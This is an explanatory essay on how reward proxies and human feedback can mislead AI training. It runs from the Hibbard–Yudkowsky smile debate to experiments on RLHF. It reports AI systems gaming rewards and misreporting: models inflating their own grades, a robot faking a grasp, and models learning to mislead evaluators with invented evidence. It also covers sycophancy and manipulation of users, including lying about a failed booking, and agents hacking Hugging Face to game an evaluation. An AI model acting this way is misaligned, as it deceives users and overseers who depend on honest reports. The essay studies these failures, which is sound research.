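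Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the scores from two fairly small open reward models were heavy-tailed. They appeared mostly light-tailed, though random text gave an ambiguous result for one model. A search for text with unusually high scores found only modest gains. This suggests that heavy tails weren't a problem for those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. Other researchers had already found that true quality fell as models over-optimised a learned reward, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and value are not independent in practice.

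### What the ratings leave out

The problems described so far come from error, but a signal that is accurate about what it measures can still mislead an AI by omitting something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, in which people care about several attributes and the AI's objective includes only some of them.

Suppose a park has 100 hours of work a week to divide between paths and soil. The park's value is the square root of the hours spent on paths plus the square root of the hours spent on soil, so each further hour on the same job helps less. Visitors notice only the paths. The park starts with 20 hours on paths and 80 on soil, which gives a value of 13.4. As the AI moves hours to the paths, the ratings rise and so does the value, up to 14.1 at an even split. After that, the ratings keep rising while the value falls.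 With all 100 hours on paths, the ratings are at their maximum, but the value is 10, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI's optimisation converges, every attribute left out of its objective ends up at the lowest possible level. If the AI still spent any hours on the soil, it could move some of them to the paths and score higher. They admit that the result may be acceptable if the minimum is tolerable, but the loss could be much worse if the AI could also dig up the topsoil and sell it to pay for more paving. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

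*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* reports a similar proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must put too little effort into the qualities those measurements omit. Measuring more qualities helps, but a park has many that no visitor reports at the gate.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

In the example of paths and soil, the ratings were a good guide until the hours were evenly split, so the owners could have used them up to that point and then changed the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in general if the objective always includes the attributes where a little more effort would currently help most. The AI must also change the world slowly compared with how often people revise its objective, must not prevent them from revising it, and must not waste resources. If it might ruin the soil for a negligible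 improvement in the paths, the only safe course is to switch it off at once. The condition on speed is hard to meet in a forest, because owners who review the objective every year can still lose trees that take a century to replace.

They also consider an AI that has to leave everything its objective omits exactly as it was. Any improvement in the score is then a real improvement, but somebody has to specify a long and largely unknown list of things to leave alone. The guarantee also requires the objective to value correctly what it includes. If the objective counts a plastic trunk as a tree, protecting the soil doesn't help.

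Another option is to combine several signals. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest research along these lines. Averaging four equally noisy ratings with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the fraction of the signal that is value from 0.36 to about 0.69. Averaging works much less well when the signals share an error. For example, a convincing plastic forest could raise the button ratings, the smiles on camera and the number of return visits together.

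The remaining possibility is to limit the AI's ability to optimise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes brings about a catastrophe, while an agent that acts simply or at random is safe. The paper's example is a coding agent for a company that runs an electricity grid. If the agent writes random code, nobody accepts its changes and the grid runs as before. Only a competent agent could find an extreme way of making the outage figures look good.

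Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a certain threshold. The threshold is worse than what an ignorant agent would achieve, but better than what people could expect from a capable agent with an unrelated goal. Their argument assumes that nearly all the outcomes a capable agent could steer towards are close to worthless for people. That is plausible for a goal chosen at random, but a goal based on visitors' ratings contains a lot of information about what people like. They answer that designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make the goal safe. The result also concerns an agent that finds the best possible policy for its objective, which no existing system does in an environment as complicated as a park.

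They also prove that the right limit on capability both averts catastrophe and produces valuable results. An AI that can only choose among three planting plans will probably pick a decent one, because none of the three is a plastic forest. If it can order any material and hire any contractor, it can also build a plastic forest, and it has only its reward to guide the choice.

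## Would a more intelligent AI reject the proxy?

An AI that can order plastic trunks and hire contractors would presumably also know that the park's owners wanted living trees. Many people react similarly to the smiling mannequins, objecting that no truly intelligent machine could be so stupid. Hibbard agreed, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it between 2003 and 2008.

### The doll and the tape recording

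The argument began in May 2003, when Hibbard, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), accused the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), where Yudkowsky worked, of overlooking politics. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI, and Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific rule that would help. In an email thread called *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) suggested making his earlier proposal compulsory, so that any learning machine above a certain computing power would need human happiness as its only initial source of reinforcement.

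Yudkowsky replied the same day with his examples of the euphoria drug and the tiny mannequins. He added that the AI would seem to work well as long as it lacked the power to replace people.

Hibbard answered that a machine that grabs whatever triggers its reward isn't intelligent. He argued that an intelligent mind uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. Its model would link happiness to family, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness to loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. He compared this to babies, who at first love their mothers for warmth, milk and smiles, and come to value much more about them as they learn. Hibbard wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, yet he has never thought of giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

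The man in the example rejects even a recording that reproduces his wife's voice perfectly, because he cares about her and listens to her voice to learn how she is. This suggests that he doesn't value the sound itself. Something in his biology or upbringing gave him that concern for her, and it's unclear that training a machine on happy voices would do the same.

Hibbard's own account of intelligence makes it more doubtful that a more intelligent AI would reject the proxy. He says the model is meant to predict how behaviour will affect the machine's values. If those values are happy faces and voices, a better model will find more ways of producing them. It would link happiness to friends and freedom, because these make people smile, but it would also predict that mannequins smile more reliably than people do.

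The comparison with babies is harder to assess. In textbook reinforcement learning, a learned attachment works like a forecast. The baby learns that her mother's arrival predicts milk, and if she cared only about milk, she would abandon her mother as soon as a machine supplied it faster. Bottle-fed children still love their parents, so their love must be more than a forecast of milk. Hibbard could say that this is his point, since simple values grew into richer ones. But babies also have brains that evolved for living with other people, and we don't know how much of their love comes from that inheritance, which an AI with a smile detector would lack.

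Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky's objection would apply to any concrete definition of values, and that leaving the goal undefined lets designers interpret it however they like. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a longer list of expressions would solve the problem, but it doesn't make Hibbard's own definition any safer.

### Telling smiles apart

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which he asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also told a story about the US Army training a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the researchers' photographs, but no better than chance on the Pentagon's. The researchers had photographed all the tanks on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

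In an exchange titled *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He also argued that any machine worth calling superintelligent would recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny smiley faces wouldn't fool it. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake as the army's, because telling cloudy days from sunny ones fitted the examples perfectly. We call the result foolish only because we know what the programmers wanted.

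A few days later Yudkowsky stated the main disagreement more precisely. Discriminating between two pictures is trivial because a program can compare their pixels, but classifying them requires deciding which ones count as positive examples, and the pictures alone don't determine that. In the forest park, the AI that bought the plastic trunks knows better than any visitor which trees are fake, but whether it counts a fake tree as a failure depends on its goal.

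Hibbard accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that he should speak of classifying as humans do. But he still expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to learn people's broad consensus on what a human being is, if agreement with people reinforced its classifications. He had already proposed such a design in 2004, in which people's agreement would keep training the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would train its behaviour. In his public summary, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called Yudkowsky's scenario contradictory because the AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human face.

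An AI can distinguish human satisfaction from an engineered proxy and still count both toward its goal without contradiction. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 design only moved the problem, since tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" could supply the agreement. He also pointed out that a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to label one as a mistake. By the time the AI can make them, they will vastly outnumber its programmers' frowns.

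In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) retold the tank story, admitting he had never found its source, and added a counting argument. Suppose a picture has only three pixels, each black or white. There are eight possible pictures and 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. If a teacher labels five of the pictures, there are still eight ways to sort the other three. For a picture 256 pixels wide and high, the number of possible pictures is 2 to the power of 65,536, so any real set of labels leaves almost all of them unlabeled. More computing power can't determine how to sort the rest, so the learner has to rely on its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others.

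The counting argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies equally to cats, and programs learn to recognise cats quite well. Their biases evidently suit ordinary photographs. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for cases unlike anything in the training examples. He mentions Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage whose life support became a moral controversy. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because none of them would show a person on life support. Hibbard's appeal to consensus works well for molecular smiley faces, which nobody mistakes for people, but less well for people on a pleasant drug or a woman who is happy with an artificial companion, because people disagree about these cases.

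### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Even if Hibbard is right that a superintelligent AI would understand happiness as well as anyone, it might still pursue a proxy. In the comments on *Magical Categories*, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that forming deep and reliable abstractions is central to intelligence, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people. But he said it might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal.

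Yudkowsky replied that this counts against Hibbard's proposal. If the machine can't tell smiles from happiness, fake smiles will satisfy it, and if it can, it may still pursue smiles because the engineers reinforced them. He imagines an AI that has learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. It behaves well as long as pleasing people is its only way to get smiles. Once it has better technology, it removes people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and makes copies.

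People often understand a purpose without sharing it. Evolution favoured sexual desire because it led to children, yet couples who know this use contraception without feeling that they are making a mistake. Tomasik (2014) similarly describes humans as rebelling against the goals their genes "intended". An AI could likewise understand that the park's owners built the rating system to protect a living forest, and still keep maximising ratings.

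A later commenter on *Magical Categories* accepts that a superintelligence would understand human values, but doubts that the first AI able to design one would. If that earlier AI passes on a crude goal, its successor will understand human values too late to correct it.

Still, it isn't obvious that smiles were "what was reinforced", as Yudkowsky's dilemma assumes. Smiles and happiness nearly always occurred together during training, so nearly every reward for a smile was also a reward for making someone happy. Two arguments from 2022 reach very different conclusions about what an AI learns from rewards like these.

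### Two explanations of the same reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward to show that something in the world has satisfied them, it must work out what it was. It may conclude that the act of sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

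In the forest park, the AI could explain its past rewards by how pleased the visitors were or by the numbers in the ratings file. If the file was always accurate during training, both explanations fit every reward equally well, so the evidence doesn't favor either. Even if the owners punished the AI for editing the file, it couldn't tell which explanation was right, because the punishment would be a low reward, and a low number in the file would explain that too.

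Like the agent with the delusion box, a capable planner could try a one-day experiment, such as entering top ratings when visitors were miserable. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a day, a failed experiment earns nothing for one day, and a successful one shows the AI how to earn 1 every day from then on. If the AI gives the file explanation only a 1% chance, the experiment is worth trying over T days when

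0.01 × 0.2 × T > 0.99 × 0.8,

which means that T has to be more than 396 days. Intelligence is no protection here. A simple program would never think of the ratings file, while a better planner would think of it and see how cheap the experiment is.

On this basis, Cohen and Hutter warn in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The argument assumes that the agent plans for the reward it expects and doesn't begin with too strong a bias towards the explanation people intended. If the AI gave the file explanation a chance of one in a million, the same experiment would take about 11,000 years to produce a net gain in expected reward. But the rewards can't supply that bias, so the designers would have to build it in another way. Cohen and colleagues discuss several approaches, including agents that imitate people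 and agents that plan only for the short term, and have concerns about all of them.

### What reward does to a learner

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents won't usually plan for reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if, given the choice, it reliably takes the reward and leaves the task unfinished rather than finishing the task without reward. He thinks most deep reinforcement learning, the kind that trains large neural networks, won't produce agents like that.

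His reason is that a reward comes after an action and strengthens whatever led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish, picking it up and carrying it. Later the robot becomes intelligent enough to understand the button and considers pressing it. It judges this plan by its existing dispositions, which are about rubbish. Pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor, so it decides not to press the button. On this view, greater intelligence protects against wireheading because it lets the agent foresee what the button would do to it.

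Turner grants that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about friends and dogs.

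Turner's argument weakens Yudkowsky's dilemma, because it means that rewarding smiles needn't produce a machine devoted to smiles. But it doesn't show that the machine will care about happiness either. Making people happy, producing smiles and pleasing the trainers all coincided with reward during training, so the AI could end up pursuing any of these or some mixture. An AI that came to want smiles for their own sake could build smiling mannequins without tampering with its reward. Turner's argument is therefore a much better reason to expect fewer forged ratings than to expect a real forest.

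Tomasik had suggested in 2014 that most agents won't fake their own rewards, because they are either too simple to know how or intelligent enough to see that doing so would defeat their current goals. He thought the outcome depends roughly on whether an agent evaluates a plan by the standards it has before acting or by those it will have afterwards. An agent that rewrote its own code to report perfect success would rate the result as excellent afterwards, but the plan is terrible by the standards it had before the change. Tomasik called this argument speculative and said he had heard of real AIs that did wirehead. He also thought it would remain very hard to specify a goal, even to define the boundary between a human being and inanimate matter. An agent whose current goal is to produce smiles would rate mannequins as excellent even by the standards it has before acting.

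Both arguments require the agent to have some other goal before it discovers how to get the reward directly. Turner concedes that a robot that hits its button by accident early in training will be more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands the consequences. In the forest park, that would mean denying the AI access to the ratings file while it learns.

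### Agents that learn mainly from reward

Turner later specified that his essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without using a model of the world to plan ahead. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a much broader range of algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest reward is much closer to the planner that Cohen and colleagues describe than to Turner's robot.

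Part of this dispute is about words, since a training algorithm can push a system towards higher reward while the trained system itself aims at something else. But Turner has also withdrawn one of his original arguments, which was that he expected agents to acquire other goals before they learned about reward. Language models are trained on text about reward and reward-seeking machines before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a system that cares mainly about its reward signal.

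The question matters more for the agents some researchers now expect, which would learn nearly everything from their own experience and never stop learning. One example from the 2025 and 2026 debate over such agents is an agent that gets a reward whenever somebody presses a red button on the wall. Those who think wireheading is avoidable expect the agent to want the button pressed, and to seize the button if it can. But they think it need not want to break open the wall and short the wire behind it, because by its present values that would destroy what it cares about. In the same way, a person can understand how cocaine works without wanting any. If the agent did short the wire once, its values would change and it would probably be hooked.

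Critics think this balance is too delicate. A slightly less intelligent agent might be content with a video of the button, and a slightly more intelligent one might start to care about the wire. They suspect that people's attachment to the real world comes from evolution and imitating others, and that an agent's own reinforcement learning can't produce it. Defenders reply that the video would soon lose its appeal because no reward follows it.

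Even the more optimistic side expects the agent to seize the button, which is already a problem if the button is meant to record people's satisfaction. An AI in the forest park that refused on principle to edit the ratings file might still put mannequins at the gate to press five all day.

### What language models have settled

A current language model can explain why a galaxy full of smiling mannequins wouldn't make anyone happy. It can also describe what different people would think about the euphoria drug, the plastic forest and the Terri Schiavo case. Hibbard was right that machines could learn the human consensus, including much of what people say about borderline cases. Yudkowsky's claim that a few labelled smiles don't contain this information still stands, but developers now train models on an enormous amount of human writing instead, in which people explain what they value and argue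 about it.

This knowledge doesn't show what a model pursues. A language model can write a convincing speech for a saint or a swindler, and must understand both to do it well. In RLHF, developers usually build the reward model from a language model, so it may also understand happiness very well, but it is trained to predict which answer a judge will choose. If the judge tends to prefer flattering answers, training will favour flattery, and a language model that understands people better will be better at flattering them, even if it could explain why the judge is wrong.

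The same knowledge could also help. By Turner's reasoning, reward strengthens thoughts a system already has. Hibbard's smile detector would have started with only facial expressions, whereas a language model starts with a detailed idea of what is good for people. Training could strengthen that idea each time it leads to a helpful answer. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart while judges prefer answers that help them, but they predict different behaviour when the answer that pleases the judge is worse for the person who asked.

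## What have AI systems trained on human feedback done?

For some tasks, researchers can check an AI's work without relying on anyone's opinion. They can test whether a program runs correctly, for example, even if a person has already approved it. This lets them study what happens when the answer that pleases the judge isn't the best one. Most of these tests use small models and artificial tasks, and those from before 2025 used systems much weaker than today's. Less evidence comes from widely used products, but it includes one failure that OpenAI described in some detail.

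### A robot hand in front of the camera

In a much-cited 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an early form of RLHF to train agents in simulated robotics and Atari games. People compared pairs of short clips and chose the better one, giving feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements. They took a person less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours. The robot therefore got one human judgement for nearly every five minutes of practice, and the reward model had to score the rest.

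Another robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators couldn't easily judge depth from the video. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

The robot only appeared to grasp the object, but the evaluators really did prefer the clips they saw, so their approval wasn't forged. The robot didn't need a plan to deceive anyone. If its hand happened to hide the object in a few early clips and people preferred those clips, training would make the movement more common. OpenAI doesn't say how often the robot did this, so the example shows only that such failures can happen.

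### Models that grade their own work

A system that writes its own ratings is a clearer case of forgery. Africa and Ting, who proved that tampering beats honest work under certain assumptions, also tested whether two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, would inflate their own grades. They trained both models for 500 rounds under each of three conditions. The models had three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence.

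| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score for the answer |
| Honest | Yes | An external score for the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so any extra inflation under Selfgrade should come from making the grade the reward.

On summaries, where scores run from 0 to 1, the self-graded Llama model's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Under the theory, a self-grading model has no incentive to write worse summaries, so something else must explain the gap in accuracy. The control model may have improved with training. Another possibility is that, because each training step adjusted both the summary and the grade that followed it, a high grade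 reinforced the summary regardless of its quality.

Africa and Ting measured grade inflation by subtracting average accuracy from the average grade. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries but about 0.20 for film reviews. They suggest that ambiguity in a task makes honest work look less promising and a guaranteed top grade more attractive. The maximum grade of 1 may also matter, because a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't overstate its accuracy by more than 0.20. A model can also inflate its grades and still do the work, as Mistral did on arithmetic, where its accuracy reached 0.75.

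Models in the Honest condition also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, although their grades had no effect on the reward. Making the grade the reward therefore added only about 0.37. On arithmetic and film reviews, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative. Some of the 0.55 may come from a flaw in the external score, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model that gives it a higher grade isn't necessarily overconfident.

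Forgery was very easy in the experiment. The models only had to write a high number where the prompt asked for one, whereas an AI in the forest park would have to discover the ratings file and learn how to change it. In a far larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand the test's automated scorer.

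### When a higher score means a worse answer

A language model can also get a high score for a poor answer without tampering with the scoring system, because reward models make mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of these mistakes in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and scored the same answers with the gold model.

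Their simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They measured how far this moves the model from its original behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n it equals

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of this number, the gold score closely followed the formula

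gold score = d × (α − βd),

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how fast the proxy's errors catch up. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then reaches its maximum of 1.0 when the model picks from about 150 answers. With 1,000 answers it is 0.95, and with 60,000 it is 0.66. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress.

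Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, which followed the formula d × (α − β ln d). They point out that the fall rules out the benign case of independent, normally distributed errors, in which the gold score would keep rising.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Penalising drift from the original model was no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked after about the same amount of drift, and the gap between proxy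 and gold scores was almost the same. So there was no sign that a more capable model exploits a reward model faster, but two models from the GPT-3 generation are weak evidence about current ones.

The main limitation is that Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's judgements, rather than people's, as the truth. If the gold model rated flattering answers too highly, as people do, their results wouldn't show any harm from those answers.

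*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when GPT-4's judgements were the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Researchers still can't predict all of these effects. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

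### Convincing but wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested with real people whether RLHF makes answers better or only makes them look better. The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks that could be checked against known solutions. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

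For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was a general model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other was trained on people's judgements of this particular kind of argument. They didn't have enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

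They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. These evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know which model had produced each answer. They approved the models' work more often after the models were trained, but the work was hardly more correct. The last two columns of the table show shares before and after training.

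| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the specialised reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing because each question had only two options.

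Before training, the question-answering model often argued badly for wrong answers, for example by switching from one option to the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more believable. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the tests people tended to write.

Some obvious alternative explanations don't fit. Evaluators used the full three minutes for questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues used the same training method but rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem. They also tried a detection method that had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately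 trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their models.

Evaluators with an hour for each passage would presumably make fewer mistakes. But Wen and colleagues note that companies often collect feedback from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on it, so three minutes may be more than evaluators usually take. The models were small even for 2024, so we can't infer from these results how often a current model misleads people. A stronger model can answer more easy questions without bluffing, but people also ask it harder ones that they are less able to check.

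### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

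The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI thinks user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included more recent data and better use of memory, the feature that carries information between conversations.

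OpenAI's usual tests looked good before the release, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval therefore influenced the outcome both as a reward in training and as a reason to launch.

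This is the best documented case of a satisfaction signal misleading the developer of a major product. But the explanation comes from the company itself, which called it an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed. User ratings probably helped cause the problem, but we can't tell whether the update would have been harmless without them.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice they enjoyed at first, but it won't help much when they keep believing the flattery. For example, a man who still believes he was right to quarrel with his brother may stay grateful to the chatbot for years.

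### Advice about other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied quarrels like this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a person had done. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives an example from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people ask others to judge their behaviour. Someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

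Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from this forum in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, 51% of the models' answers were that the writer wasn't at fault. On a separate set of ordinary requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The models' replies endorsed it far more often, by 47 percentage points on average if the preprint's chart is read literally. They also endorsed 47% of actions in a collection of statements about deception, self-harm and other problematic behaviour.

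The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts where people had condemned the writer. For the advice requests and the problematic actions, they based the percentages only on replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the person did. The typical model gave such a reply to only about 1,400 of the 6,560 problematic statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements, which is still worrying but much less than half.

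Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattering advice affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict and an AI's reply, then answered as if they were the person seeking advice. In another, 800 participants talked with an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering or a non-flattering AI and asked them for ratings on seven-point scales.

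| Effect of flattery | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would encourage replies that make people less willing to apologise.

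In the second experiment, it is less certain that participants should have apologised, since nobody heard the other side of the conflict. A participant who was in the right may have been well served by the flattering AI. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and researchers didn't check whether they later apologised. Since everyone talked to one AI or the other, we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much came from the other AI persuading people that they were partly at fault.

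The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. According to The Decoder, the effect was no weaker when the reply had a neutral, machine-like tone or when people were told that it came from an AI. People feel less comforted by a sympathetic message when they know a machine wrote it, but to resist the effect of sycophantic advice, they would need to know that it was biased in their favour, not just that an AI wrote it.

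### Flattery in current models

Cheng and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced. Newer models may flatter less. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports sycophancy scores from Anthropic's automated audit, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and the earlier Opus 5 averaged 1.77, each across roughly 4,000 investigations.

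These scores are low, but they come from the models' own developer and are hard to compare with the earlier results. Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a polite reply that takes the user's side in a family quarrel might not count. A low average can also include rare but serious cases. If every conversation scored either 1 or 10, an average of 1.60 would mean that one in fifteen scored 10.

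Other researchers have designed tests that try to capture more than a single reply. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy when a user keeps up the pressure over many turns, while *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audits several generations of Google's Gemini models along several dimensions. *Pander Score* (2026) treats sycophancy as a matter of degree. It also cites an April 2026 article in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. If that finding holds, developers may reintroduce sycophancy when they try to make a model friendlier, even if they never train it on users' ratings.

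### Targeting the users who can be persuaded

So far, models trained on human feedback have mostly found answers that people already like. An AI that creates altered evaluators would instead change people so that they like what it can provide. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four kinds of conversation, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

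| Conversation | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish they already had | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Lie about the failure, ignore it or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | Taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers |
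| Politics | Agreement with their views | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The model had received safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations at first. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Only some of this behavior involves changing the evaluator. The simulated therapy patients already wanted to take drugs, so the model gave them an answer they would like. In the advice conversations, it made hesitant users more likely to take a risk, and they then gave higher ratings because they enjoyed it. The ticket agent sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If the user then lost interest in the trip, the failed booking no longer disappointed them.

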